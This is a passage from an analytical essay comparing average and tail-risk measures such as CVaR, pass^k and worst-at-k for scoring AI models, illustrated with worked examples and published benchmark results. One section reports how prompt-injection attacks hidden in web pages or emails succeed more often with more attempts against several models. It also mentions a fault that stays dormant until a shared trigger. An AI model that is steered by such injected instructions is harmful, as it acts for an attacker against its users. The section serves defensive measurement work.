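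Gneiting proved that no scoring function works for CVaR, and groups F and G show why. The true CVaR is 5 in both groups, so if a scoring function did work, a forecast of 5 would have the lowest expected penalty in each. The expected penalty in the pool is the average of the expected penalties in the two groups, so a forecast of 5 would minimise that too. But the pool's true CVaR is 6.25, so the wrong forecast would have the lowest expected penalty.

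This proof uses only the failure of betweenness. Ziegel (2013), in *Coherence and elicitability*, credits the general argument to Osband and extends Gneiting's result to every spectral risk measure except the average. Ziegel also notes that Weber connected the same property of mixtures to time consistency in 2006. The failure of betweenness therefore causes both the changes of mind and the trouble with forecasts.

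The solution is to ask for two numbers. Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, proved that VaR and CVaR are elicitable as a pair, which refuted a conjecture that such combinations were generally impossible. If a forecaster reports $v$ for VaR and $r$ for CVaR, and an answer then has loss $\ell$, one scoring function of the kind they describe is

$$S(v, r;\, \ell) = \log r + \frac{1}{r}\left(v + \frac{\max(\ell - v,\, 0)}{\lambda}\right), \qquad r > 0.$$

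The expected value of the expression in brackets is Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula with $v$ as the threshold. Reporting the true VaR minimizes it, and the minimum is the true CVaR, $C$. That leaves $\log r + C/r$, which is lowest when $r = C$, so the forecaster does best by reporting both numbers truthfully.

The earlier proof doesn't apply to the pair, because the two groups no longer have the same correct forecast. The correct forecast is (0, 5) for F, (5, 5) for G and (5, 6.25) for the pool. Fissler and Ziegel's result requires VaR to be unique. The patchy model fails on exactly 10% of prompts, so any threshold from 0 to 6 is equally good and its VaR isn't unique. The formula still picks out the right CVaR.

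*Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) concludes that only joint estimates of CVaR and VaR can be compared. A developer who publishes a CVaR forecast should therefore publish the VaR with it, and so should anyone who offers a competing forecast.

Outsiders must also check a forecast against the population it covers. Suppose a developer forecasts CVaR every week. All the users come from F in half of the weeks and from G in the other half, and the developer correctly forecasts 5 every time. An auditor who pools the year's answers will find a CVaR of 6.25 and may accuse the developer of understating the risk by a fifth. Correct forecasts of the average would have alternated between 0.5 and 5, and their mean of 2.75 would have matched the year's average.

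How much an evaluator should want elicitability depends on the amount of data. With millions of graded answers for a single release, outsiders can calculate the CVaR in real use and compare it directly with the forecast. Elicitability matters more when outsiders rank several forecasters over many weeks, with few answers each week, or when a forecaster's reward depends on the score. It isn't a concern for the rates that Williams and colleagues forecast for ChatGPT, since those are averages of zeros and ones. If everyone agrees that the VaR is 0, CVaR is the average divided by the tail fraction, so a score for the average is enough.

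*Expectiles* are elicitable without a second number, and Ziegel shows that they are the only coherent measures that depend only on the distribution of losses and have this property. An expectile is the number $x$ that satisfies

$$w\,\mathbb{E}[\max(L-x,\,0)] = \mathbb{E}[\max(x-L,\,0)],$$

where the weight $w$ is at least 1. If $w = 1$, it is the average. With $w = 99$, it is 0.67 for Model A and 1.47 for Model B, so A is better. Expectiles satisfy betweenness, but they don't satisfy independence. With the same weight, the steady model scores better than the patchy one on the original prompts (5 against 5.5) and worse once three quarters of the pool is harmless (4.9 against 4.3).

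*What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) points out that expectiles, unlike CVaR, aren't always additive when two kinds of harm rise and fall together: the expectile of the total harm can differ from the sum of the separate expectiles. An evaluator who switched from CVaR to expectiles would therefore replace one awkward property with another.

### The Allais choices

The best-known argument against independence comes from two choices that the French economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Ahmed, in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, presents them as a draw of a number from 1 to 100. With the usual prizes, the gambles are these:

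| Gamble | Number 1 | Numbers 2 to 11 | Numbers 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure million | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Small risk | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| 11% chance | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| 10% chance | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Most people prefer the sure million to the gamble with a small risk of winning nothing, but prefer the 10% chance of $5 million to the 11% chance of $1 million. Within each pair, the options' payoffs differ only for the numbers 1 to 11, and for those numbers the payoffs in the first pair match those in the second. Independence therefore requires anyone who chooses the sure million to choose the 11% chance of $1 million too.

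No assignment of utilities to the amounts of money can explain both preferences. Let $u_1$ and $u_5$ be the utilities of $1 million and $5 million, and let the utility of nothing be 0. Preferring the sure million implies that $0.11\,u_1 > 0.10\,u_5$, while preferring the 10% chance implies that $0.11\,u_1 < 0.10\,u_5$.

In *Replies to Commentators* (2017), Buchak defends these choices by pointing to how badly things could go. The sure million has a much higher minimum than the alternative, which carries a small risk of paying nothing. In the other pair, both gambles will probably pay nothing, so a person might as well try for the larger prize. Buchak cites a 1968 study by MacCrimmon, who asked people to choose and then to pick the more logical of two prepared arguments. In one experiment, 40% made the Allais choices and 80% picked the argument for those choices. In another, which described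 the options more qualitatively, 50% picked that argument.

The philosopher James Joyce offers a different explanation, that people overvalue losses relative to what they regard as the status quo. Joyce and Buchak both consider that irrational. The evidence on people's reasons is thin. In a 2003 study by Oliver that used health outcomes instead of money, 14 of 38 people made the corresponding choices, and seven of those 14 explained both. Two gave reasons like Buchak's, two like Joyce's, and three a mixture. Ahmed adds that people's actual choices may be irrelevant to what is rational.

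### Theories that weight outcomes by rank

In 1982, the economist John Quiggin proposed *rank-dependent utility*, a theory that allows the Allais choices. A person still has a utility for each outcome, but the weight of an outcome depends on both its probability and its rank among the possible outcomes. An evaluator who follows this theory needs a severity scale and a set of weights for the ranks.

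Buchak uses the same formula and defends it as an account of what rational people may do. The formula starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each successive increase in utility, multiplied by $r(p)$, where $p$ is the chance of doing at least that well. If $r(p) = p$, this is expected utility. If $r$ is convex, such as $r(p) = p^2$, uncertain improvements are weighted by less than their probability, so the worst outcomes matter more than under expected utility.

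With $r(p) = p^2$ and utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for the three prizes, the sure million has a value of 1 and the small risk $0.99^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.9901$. The 11% chance has a value of $0.11^2 = 0.0121$ and the 10% chance $0.1^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.02$. The sure million and the 10% chance have the higher values, which matches the usual preferences.

This is still far from CVaR. The function $p^n$ gives the expected utility of the worst of $n$ independent draws, so Buchak's example ($n = 2$) scores a model by the worse of two answers. By that measure, Model B is still better than Model A (0.030 against 0.040), and an evaluator would need an exponent of about 32 to prefer A.

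CVaR itself can't reproduce the Allais choices. At a tail fraction of 10%, it ranks the sure million above its alternative, but it rates the two gambles in the second choice equally because the worst 10% of outcomes pay nothing in both. No other tail fraction reproduces the choices either, whatever utilities the prizes have. The Allais choices support giving gradually more weight to worse outcomes, as some spectral measures do, but not ignoring everything outside the tail.

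Buchak accepts that in this theory a gamble inside a larger gamble has no fixed value, because its contribution depends on what else could happen. Buchak considers this a strength because it makes people look at the outcomes that ultimately matter. Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg object that money isn't such an outcome, because a million dollars is itself a gamble over many possible lives. When they modelled each prize as a spread of possible utilities, the theory could reproduce the Allais choices only if the spreads were implausibly narrow. Buchak replies that more realistic, lopsided spreads make the choices easier to reproduce, and that people in a thought experiment treat the prizes as final outcomes.

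Their objection also applies to severity scales. Suppose the steady model's loss of 5 means a 5% chance of a harm of 100, and the patchy model's loss of 6 means a 6% chance of the same harm. The average losses are still 5 and 0.6. But if we calculate CVaR from the harms themselves, the steady model's score rises from 5 to 50 while the patchy model's stays at 6, so the ranking reverses. An evaluator who uses CVaR therefore has to decide whether losses measure an answer's actual harm or its expected harm, a choice that doesn't affect the average.

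### Adding harms instead of pooling prompts

Quiggin's theory weakens independence. Yaari (1987), in *The Dual Theory of Choice under Risk*, replaces it with an axiom about mixing payments instead of probabilities. The Experimental Economics Center (2006) gives the formal version, in which a mixture combines the outcomes of two gambles rank by rank, the best with the best and the worst with the worst. If $X$ is at least as good as $Y$, it must stay so after both are mixed with the same $Z$ in this way. Under Yaari's axioms, people rank gambles by

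$$\int_0^1 f\big(G(t)\big)\,dt,$$

where $G(t)$ is the probability that the payment exceeds $t$ and $f$ is a function that never decreases. This is the distortion risk measure again, with payments in place of losses.

In an evaluation, Yaari's axiom applies when a second kind of harm is added to the same prompts. Suppose the steady and patchy models both leak private data on 10% of prompts, which adds a loss of 4 on each of those prompts, and the patchy model's leaks fall on the prompts where it already fails. The steady model's CVaR rises from 5 to 9 and the patchy model's from 6 to 10, so their order stays the same. CVaR therefore satisfies a kind of independence, but for adding harms instead of pooling prompts.

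Evaluators add different harms together, but Yaari's axiom applies only when those harms rank all the prompts in the same order, which they rarely do. Evaluators also pool prompts whenever they combine categories, languages or groups of users, so von Neumann and Morgenstern's axiom fits their work better. The average satisfies both axioms.

### Axioms written for a bank regulator

Yaari's axioms allow any distortion measure. Wang and Zitikis (2020), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for the Expected Shortfall*, set out four axioms that single out CVaR. The first two require the score to be monotonic and to depend only on the distribution of losses. The third, *prudence*, requires that if a sequence of approximations converges to the true loss, their scores must not converge to a value below the true loss's score.

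The fourth axiom, *no reward for concentration*, does the most to single out CVaR. If every part of a bank's portfolio suffers its largest losses at once, as can happen in a financial crisis, then holding several assets hasn't usefully spread the bank's risks, and the regulator shouldn't lower its capital requirement for doing so. Formally, there must be some event $A$ such that $\rho(X+Y) = \rho(X) + \rho(Y)$ whenever both losses are at least as large inside $A$ as anywhere outside it. Wang and Zitikis prove that, apart from the choice of units, only CVaR satisfies all four axioms, and that its tail fraction is the probability of $A$. As an example, they plot three American stock indices in 2009, whose worst six days coincided. Those days were 2.4% of the trading year, close to the 2.5% tail that international rules use.

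An evaluator might take $A$ to be the 1% of prompts from people who are trying to break the model. If dangerous advice and data leaks are both at their worst on those prompts, the axiom requires their combined score to equal the sum of their separate scores. This is convenient for teams that measure the harms separately. But the axiom was originally meant to protect capital requirements from false discounts, and an evaluator has no capital requirement. Even in finance, *Risk Concentration and the Mean-Expected Shortfall Criterion* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2021) calls the axiom "arguably quite strong". The paper replaces it with a general aversion to concentration and, with three standard axioms, still derives CVaR.

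The average also satisfies the axiom of no reward for concentration, since the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages. In Wang and Zitikis's theorem, the prudence axiom excludes it. Suppose a bank approximates a loss by adding a one-in-$k$ chance of a profit of $k$. As $k$ grows, the extra profit becomes less likely and the approximation converges to the true loss, but its average stays 1 too low, which prudence forbids. This example requires unlimited profits, which are impossible on a severity scale that starts at 0. On such a scale the average satisfies all four axioms, so an evaluator can't use them to justify replacing it with CVaR.

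## Worst cases among what: answers, prompts, users or deployments?

A tail measure averages the worst outcomes, so evaluators must first define an outcome. It could be a single answer, a prompt, a user, or everything a model does after one release. This choice can greatly change a tail measure, but it doesn't affect the overall average as long as each prompt and each user is weighted in proportion to use.

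### Models C and D

Model C fails on 1% of its answers to every prompt. Model D always fails on 1% of prompts and never fails on the rest. Each failure has a loss of 1. Both models fail on 1% of answers, so they have the same average loss, 0.01, and the same CVaR over answers at every tail fraction.

If the evaluator ranks prompts by prompt failure probability, D looks far worse. It fails every time on its worst 1% of prompts, while C fails 1% of the time on every prompt. But if someone tries each prompt 100 times, C looks far worse. Its chance of failing at least once on any given prompt is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%, while D still fails only on the same 1% of prompts.

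| What the evaluator measures | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss on the worst 1% of answers | 1 | 1 |
| Average loss on the worst 1% of prompts | 0.01 | 1 |
| Prompts with at least one failure in 100 tries | 63% | 1% |
| Chance of at least one failure on 100 random prompts | 63% | 63% |

The second and third rows combine the two sources of chance in opposite ways:

$$\operatorname{CVaR}_\lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[L \mid x]\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,\mathbb{E}[\max(L_1,\dots,L_k) \mid x]\,\big].$$

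The first expression averages the answers to each prompt and then looks at the tail across prompts. The second takes the worst of $k$ answers to each prompt and then averages across prompts. Among all models that fail on 1% of answers, C has the best score on the first and the worst on the second, and D has the reverse. This difference appears even with pass/fail grades, although such grades can't reverse a ranking when the evaluator takes the tail of single answers.

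Which measure matters depends on what people can do. Someone who has one harmful request and can retry it 100 times has a 63% chance of success with C and a 1% chance with D. Someone who knows D's weak prompts and is willing to use any of them succeeds on the first try. The developer can block those prompts if it can recognise them, whereas C has no particular prompts to block.

### Scores for repeated tries

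OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) includes a score of the second kind. Physicians wrote the scoring criteria for its 5,000 health conversations, and an answer's score is the points it earns divided by the points available. The *worst-at-k* score takes the lowest score among $k$ answers to each conversation and averages these over the conversations. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, reports that worst-case performance was a third lower.

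HealthBench also has a "Hard" subset of 1,000 conversations, chosen for their difficult prompts. Worst-at-k instead selects bad answers, so a model could do well on one measure and badly on the other. Most published scores are still averages. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), which covers 610 mental health conversations, Claude Opus 5 has a mean score of 0.620 overall and 0.415 on the 119 hard ones. Neither score measures how much worse a second answer to the same person might be. Evaluators can also select prompts by what is at stake. In *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025), Wang, Tang and colleagues weighted clinical questions by severity and found that six models did 13.3% worse in high-risk scenarios. Two of the six lead authors work for the company that makes the highest-scoring model.

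For agents, the usual measure is pass^k (read "pass hat k"), which Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced for customer service tasks. It is the chance that all $k$ independent tries at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ tries at a task, an unbiased estimate is

$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right].$$

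The older measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ tries succeeds. It suits programming, where a test can pick out the try that worked, but a customer whose refund went to the wrong account gets no benefit from a later try that would have gone well. With pass/fail grades, pass^k is 1 minus the expected worst loss in $k$ tries, so at $k = 100$ it is 37% for C and 99% for D.

Two current models show roughly this contrast. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times. A program checked whether the agent had left the company's records exactly as they should be.

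| | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on one try | 58.3% | 57.4% |
| Success on all 20 tries (pass^20) | 46.9% | 17.6% |
| At least one success in 20 tries | 71.0% | 93.9% |
| Tasks passed every time | 231 | 68 |
| Tasks passed sometimes | 129 | 408 |
| Tasks never passed | 147 | 31 |

Astra's failures are mostly like D's, and Kimi's are mostly like C's. A company that needs the same task done correctly every day would prefer Astra, while one that can check the result and try again would prefer Kimi. The pass^20 figures are slightly too high because Li and colleagues raised each task's observed success rate to the 20th power, which gives a task with 19 successes in 20 tries a score of 0.36. Counting only the tasks that passed every time gives 46% for Astra and 13% for Kimi. Some of the variation between tries comes from the simulated customers, who worded their replies differently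 each time.

A task that a model never passes may be faulty. Researchers found errors in 24 of the original 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used only the other 26. But faulty tasks can't explain most of the 147 that Astra never passed. Kimi passed all but 31 of the 507 tasks at least once, so at least 116 of those 147 can be passed.

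Rabanser and colleagues also measure consistency directly. They average $(2p-1)^2$ over tasks, where $p$ is the success rate on each task, which gives 0.96 for C and 1 for D. An agent that failed every task every time would also get 1, so this measure is useful only alongside the success rate. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging it with other qualities could hide a rare catastrophe.

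Most agents fall between C and D. On τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, *GRADUS* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds on 90% of single tries and passes 82% of tasks on all three tries. If every task had the same 90% chance, it would pass 73% of tasks on all three tries, and if each task either always passed or always failed, it would pass 90%. In *E-Bench* (2026), Kimi K3 averages 74% on single tries and passes 59% of tasks three times in a row, compared with the 40% expected if every task had the same chance. *SEATauBench* (2026) divides pass^k by the single-try rate to make it easier to compare consistency between agents with different success rates. For Opus 4.5, this ratio is 0.91.

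### How many attempts does an attacker get?

Developers use the same idea to report how well models resist *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the model will read. The *attack success rate* for an *attempt budget* of $k$ is the share of test scenarios in which at least one of $k$ attempts works.

In a test by the security firm Gray Swan, a single strong attack worked against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. If every scenario had the same 4.7% chance on each independent attempt, the rate would be 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. If the attack always worked in 4.7% of scenarios and never in the others, the rate would stay at 4.7%.

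Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain why such curves rise slowly. They studied repeated attacks on several models with 159 harmful prompts. If a single attempt with a given prompt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$, which approaches 1 quickly. The average over prompts rose much more slowly, because a few prompts had a very small $p$ and remained unbroken after many attempts. Suppose $p$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across prompts. After ten attempts, 9% of prompts are still unbroken, compared with 0.1% if $p$ were one half for every prompt.

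The result for one budget therefore doesn't determine the result for another. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts for Opus 5, against 5.5% for Opus 4.8. A rate of 2.0% per attempt would reach 26% within 15 attempts if all scenarios were equally vulnerable. OpenAI published an average rate of 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks hidden in material that an agent reads, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. That figure can't be compared with Anthropic's 2.0%, because the tests and the counting differ.

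Attack success also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, the attack success rate was 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200. Safeguards reduced the rate after 200 attempts to 57.1%.

Testing models with the same attack budget can still hide differences between them. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) compare a model that gives in at once with one that resists nine attempts and gives in on the tenth. With a budget of ten attempts, attacks on both models have a 100% success rate. Publishing the success rate at every budget avoids this. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) also want evaluators to fix their budgets in advance, which would stop a developer from choosing the most flattering one afterwards.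 The right budget depends on the attacker. A person typing by hand might give up after ten attempts, while a program could make thousands unless the developer blocks it.

### Whose losses fill the tail?

Some of the worst answers can go to users whom the model serves well on average. In groups F and G, a quarter of the worst 10% of answers go to users in F, whose average loss is 0.5. If the evaluator instead ranks users by their average loss over many conversations, the worst-off 10% of users all belong to G, where the average loss is 5.

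How Model D's failures are spread across users depends on who sends the prompts on which it always fails. Suppose every user has 100 conversations. If those prompts turn up at random in everybody's conversations, D's users fare the same as C's. But the failing prompts might all be in one language, used only by 1% of users, who write in no other. Those users would get 100 failures each, and everyone else would get none. With C, the unluckiest 1% of users average between four and five failures each.

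Both models cause the same number of failures, so is the uneven distribution worse? Philosophers and economists have approached such questions by asking what people would choose behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing which person they will turn out to be. In 1953, the economist John Harsanyi argued that people behind the veil should assume an equal chance of being anyone. A rational person who maximises expected utility would then choose the arrangement with the highest average utility, and so would be indifferent between C and D.

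John Rawls reached a different conclusion in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Behind Rawls's veil, people have no basis for assigning probabilities, and they are choosing the basic rules of a society in which they will spend their whole lives. Rawls argued that they would make the worst position as good as possible, a rule that favours C. Harsanyi objected in 1975 that a person who always followed this rule would turn down a much better job in another city because the plane there might crash. Rawls had already said that the rule was not meant for small-scale decisions, such as how a doctor should treat patients. Most evaluations of a chatbot are probably closer to the doctor's decision than to the design of a society.

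Buchak takes a position between them in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017). As in Harsanyi's version, people have an equal chance of being anyone, but Buchak's theory of rational choice allows them to give extra weight to worse outcomes. Buchak argues that when we choose for others without knowing their attitudes to risk, we should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude. The interests of people who are worse off then get more weight, but other people's interests still count.

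With the function $r(p) = p^2$ from the earlier example, C scores 0.010 and the uneven version of D scores 0.020. D would have to confine its failures to 0.5% of users to be as good as C. Under Harsanyi's criterion, 1% would be low enough, and under Rawls's, no share above zero would be low enough.

Buchak's argument is a reason to give some failures extra weight even though all are equally severe. But the argument is about people, so it supports giving extra weight to the worst-off users. CVaR over answers can't distinguish C from D.

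The comparison also assumes that a user's losses add up. If one failure is enough to ruin someone's life, then after 100 conversations C has ruined the lives of 63% of users, and the uneven version of D has ruined the lives of 1%. Almost anyone behind the veil would choose D in that case.

### One user's risk and the designer's

A model's user and its designer can want different things from it even if they have the same attitude to risk, because the user faces one decision and the designer faces millions. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, gives the example of an automated rescue centre that can send its team to only one of two accidents. At the first, the team is certain to save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. Many reasonable people would choose the first.

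If a designer's software runs 100 such centres, always choosing the first accident saves 100 people. Always choosing the second saves 150 on average, and the chance of saving fewer than 100 is less than one in 2,000 if the outcomes are independent, so even a quite cautious designer could choose the second. With $r(p) = p^2$ again, the gamble is worth 0.75 lives at a single centre, less than the one certain life, but about 141 lives across all 100 centres, more than the certain 100.

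Before we can say how much risk an artificial agent should take, we have to decide whether it acts for the individual user or for those who design and regulate it. Thoma calls this the *moral proxy problem*. Neither perspective is a mistake. An evaluator who looks at the range of outcomes for one user takes the user's perspective, and one who looks at the total over a deployment takes the designer's.

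The economist Paul Samuelson discussed the same gamble in 1963, with money instead of lives. He had offered a colleague a coin-toss bet that would win $200 or lose $100. The colleague refused, but was willing to take 100 such bets. Samuelson called this a "fallacy of large numbers". He proved that someone who maximises expected utility, and who would refuse a single bet at any level of wealth the bets could lead to, must also refuse the 100 bets. After 99 bets, such a person would refuse the last one, so the offer of 100 bets is really an offer of 99. The same reasoning removes the 99th bet, and so on down to none.

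The designer can avoid this proof's conclusion by committing to all 100 gambles at once, like Buchak's resolute chooser. But Samuelson also pointed out that, contrary to a common belief, adding bets makes the total less predictable, even though the average result per bet becomes more predictable. The total's standard deviation grows from $150 for one bet to $1,500 for 100, and the largest possible loss grows from $100 to $10,000. Insurance works because many people divide the risks between them, and adding more risks isn't enough. Similarly, a million extra conversations make a developer's failure rate more predictable without making any user safer.

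### Failures with a shared cause

Large numbers make a failure rate predictable only if the failures are independent. Suppose two models will each have a million conversations, with a 0.1% chance of failing in any one of them, so the expected number of failures is 1,000 for both. The first model's failures are independent, so it will almost certainly have between 900 and 1,100. The second model has a 1% chance of containing a hidden fault that makes it fail in 10% of conversations, and otherwise never fails, so it will have either no failures or about 100,000.

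Let $K$ be the number of failures in $n$ conversations, and let $q$ be the failure rate once we know whether the fault is present. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(K) = n\,\mathbb{E}[q(1-q)] + n^2\operatorname{Var}(q).$$

For the first model, $q$ is always 0.001, so the second term is zero and the standard deviation is about 32. For the second model, $q$ is either 0 or 0.1, and the standard deviation is about 9,950. The first term's contribution to the standard deviation grows with $\sqrt{n}$, so it shrinks relative to the total as conversations accumulate. The second term's contribution grows in proportion to $n$, so it does not shrink.

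CVaR over conversations is the same for both models, since each conversation has the same chance of failure. CVaR over deployments differs, because in the worst 1% of deployments the first model has about 1,084 failures on average and the second has 100,000.

Shared causes are common in AI systems because every copy of a model has the same parameters and often runs on the same software. In Anthropic's cybersecurity exercises, one kind of misconfiguration exposed several Claude models to the internet. A prompt that a model handles badly can also become a shared cause. If a news story or a published attack raises the share of D's failing prompts from 1% to 10% of all prompts, D's failure rate rises to 10%, while C's stays at 1% whatever people ask. A model that does very badly on some test prompts is therefore more likely to have deployments that go very badly.

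Someone who simply adds up harms will be indifferent between the independent failures and the shared fault. One reason to disagree is that 100,000 failures at the same time may do more than 100 times the harm of 1,000, for example by overwhelming hospitals. An evaluator can include this in the average by assigning a loss to the whole deployment instead of to each answer. Another reason is that developers release few models. A company that releases ten models with this risk has about a 90% chance of never seeing the fault, so it can't tell from its own record whether 1% was the right estimate.

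Monitoring can reverse the comparison. A fault that affects 10% of conversations will almost certainly appear within the first hundred. If the developer notices it and withdraws the model after 10,000 conversations, the fault causes about 1,000 failures instead of 100,000. Since the fault has only a 1% chance of being present, the expected number of failures is 10, while the model with independent failures still produces about 1,000. But monitoring doesn't help if the developer can't recognise the failures in time, for example because the bad answers look like good ones, or because the fault stays dormant until thousands of copies meet the same trigger on the same day.

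## Do average and worst-case scores rank real models differently?

The examples so far used invented models, with numbers chosen to make the two standards disagree. The evidence on real models is limited, but it shows much less disagreement. In one direct test with eleven models, replacing the average with CVaR reversed the order of one of the 55 pairs.

### Eleven models and 901 sensitive prompts

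*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) gave each model the same 901 prompts on socially sensitive subjects and collected one answer to each. Three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) judged every answer without being told which model had written it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were also among the models tested.

The researchers converted the judges' ratings into four harm scores between 0 and 1, for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and factual unreliability. They combined the three judges with a formula that leans towards the harshest one. If two judges give an answer 0 and the third gives it 1, the combined score is 0.78, whereas a plain average would be 0.33. The loss for the answer, called its *cumulative log-risk*, is then

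$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{4} \ln(1-h_i),$$

where $h_i$ is the combined score for one kind of harm. (A tiny added constant prevents the logarithm of zero.) The scale is steep near the top. An answer with a score of 0.9 for bias and 0 for everything else has a loss of 2.3, and raising the 0.9 to 0.99 doubles the loss to 4.6.

The two measures are the average loss over all prompts and the CVaR, which is the average loss over the worst 5% of prompts (about 45 per model). Abhishek and colleagues resampled the prompts 10,000 times to estimate the uncertainty.

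| Model | Average | CVaR, worst 5% | 95% interval for CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.69 | 1.31 to 2.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.78 | 3.30 to 4.25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.50 | 3.15 to 3.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.560 | 3.87 | 3.48 to 4.27 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.589 | 3.90 | 3.34 to 4.67 |
| GPT-4o | 0.748 | 4.52 | 4.07 to 4.94 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.209 | 5.29 | 4.95 to 5.61 |
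| DeepSeek Chat | 1.296 | 5.73 | 5.11 to 6.49 |
| Mistral Large | 1.322 | 5.99 | 5.28 to 6.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.968 | 7.93 | 6.65 to 9.33 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.40 | 6.89 to 10.17 |

Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro change places, so the rank correlation between the two columns is 0.99. Their averages differ by 0.014, while the 95% interval for each average extends about 0.06 either way, so their order by average could easily be chance. Their CVaR intervals overlap too. Models with overlapping intervals can still differ, and comparing the differences on the same prompts is a more sensitive test. By that test, 44 of the 55 pairs have clearly different CVaRs, but the paper gives individual results for only six pairs, which don't include this one.

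These numbers don't support some of the paper's claims. Abhishek and colleagues state in the abstract that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in tail exposure, but wherever two models' CVaRs differ by a factor of two, their averages differ by a factor of at least 2.8. In an appendix, they present gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek Chat as a "decision flip" between the two measures, although these models rank seventh and eighth by both. They also write that CVaR separates the models more widely than the average does. The gap is wider in points but smaller as a ratio, since the worst model's average is about 14 times the best model's and its CVaR is only five times as high.

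Those ratios depend on the severity scale. The paper also reports an *any-harm score*, which is the log-risk without the logarithm and runs from 0 to 1. On that scale, the worst model's average is six times the best model's, but its CVaR is only 1.3 times as high, because the worst answers of nearly every model are close to the maximum of 1. The scale also affects the ranking. Three pairs of models now change places between average and CVaR, and two more pairs have the same CVaR to three decimals.

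The log-risk average already gives extra weight to bad outcomes because it uses the harshest judge and a logarithm. An evaluator who replaced a plainer average with CVaR might therefore see more reversals. But reversals are still few when models are ranked separately for each kind of harm on the 0-to-1 scale. Three pairs of models change places for bias, two for fairness, three for ethics and two for factual reliability. In each pair, the two models' averages are within 13% of each other.

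### Choices that change the order at least as much

Whether one reversal in 55 pairs is a lot depends on how easily other choices change the ranking. In Abhishek and colleagues' study, leaving out either of two judges reversed three pairs in the CVaR ranking, and leaving out the third judge reversed none. Changing the tail fraction from 5% to 10% or to 2.5% reversed one pair each time. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, a 2026 paper, ranked six models under twelve differently worded versions of a judge's instructions. On average, two versions disagreed on 5% to 6% of pairs, mostly among models in the middle of the ranking.

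Other comparisons of average and stricter scores also show few reversals. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, reports the average loss and the CVaR over the worst 10% for four small open models, and both measures rank the models in the same order. The loss is the text's improbability under another language model, which isn't a measure of harm. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) tests seven newer models on 615 business questions, first with partial credit and then with credit only for complete answers. Two neighbouring pairs swap places under the stricter score. In one pair, Claude Fable 5 overtakes Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the confidence intervals overlap. The questions test ability, and the stricter score changes how each answer is graded instead of measuring only the worst answers.

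| Source | Change | Models | Pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abhishek and colleagues | Average to CVaR, log-risk | 11 | 1 of 55 |
| Abhishek and colleagues | Average to CVaR, any-harm score | 11 | 3 of 55, plus 2 ties |
| Abhishek and colleagues | Average to CVaR, one kind of harm | 11 | 2 or 3 of 55 |
| Zhou | Average to CVaR, improbability of text | 4 | 0 of 6 |
| *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* | Partial credit to complete answers | 7 | 2 of 21 |
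| Abhishek and colleagues | Three judges to two, CVaR | 11 | 0 or 3 of 55 |
| Abhishek and colleagues | Log-risk to the largest of the four harm scores, CVaR | 11 | 4 of 55 |
| *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* | Wording of the judge's instructions | 6 | about 0.8 of 15 |

In SHARP, the definition of the loss and the choice of judges affected the ranking more than the choice between average and CVaR. The five SHARP comparisons use the same answers, so they aren't independent evidence.

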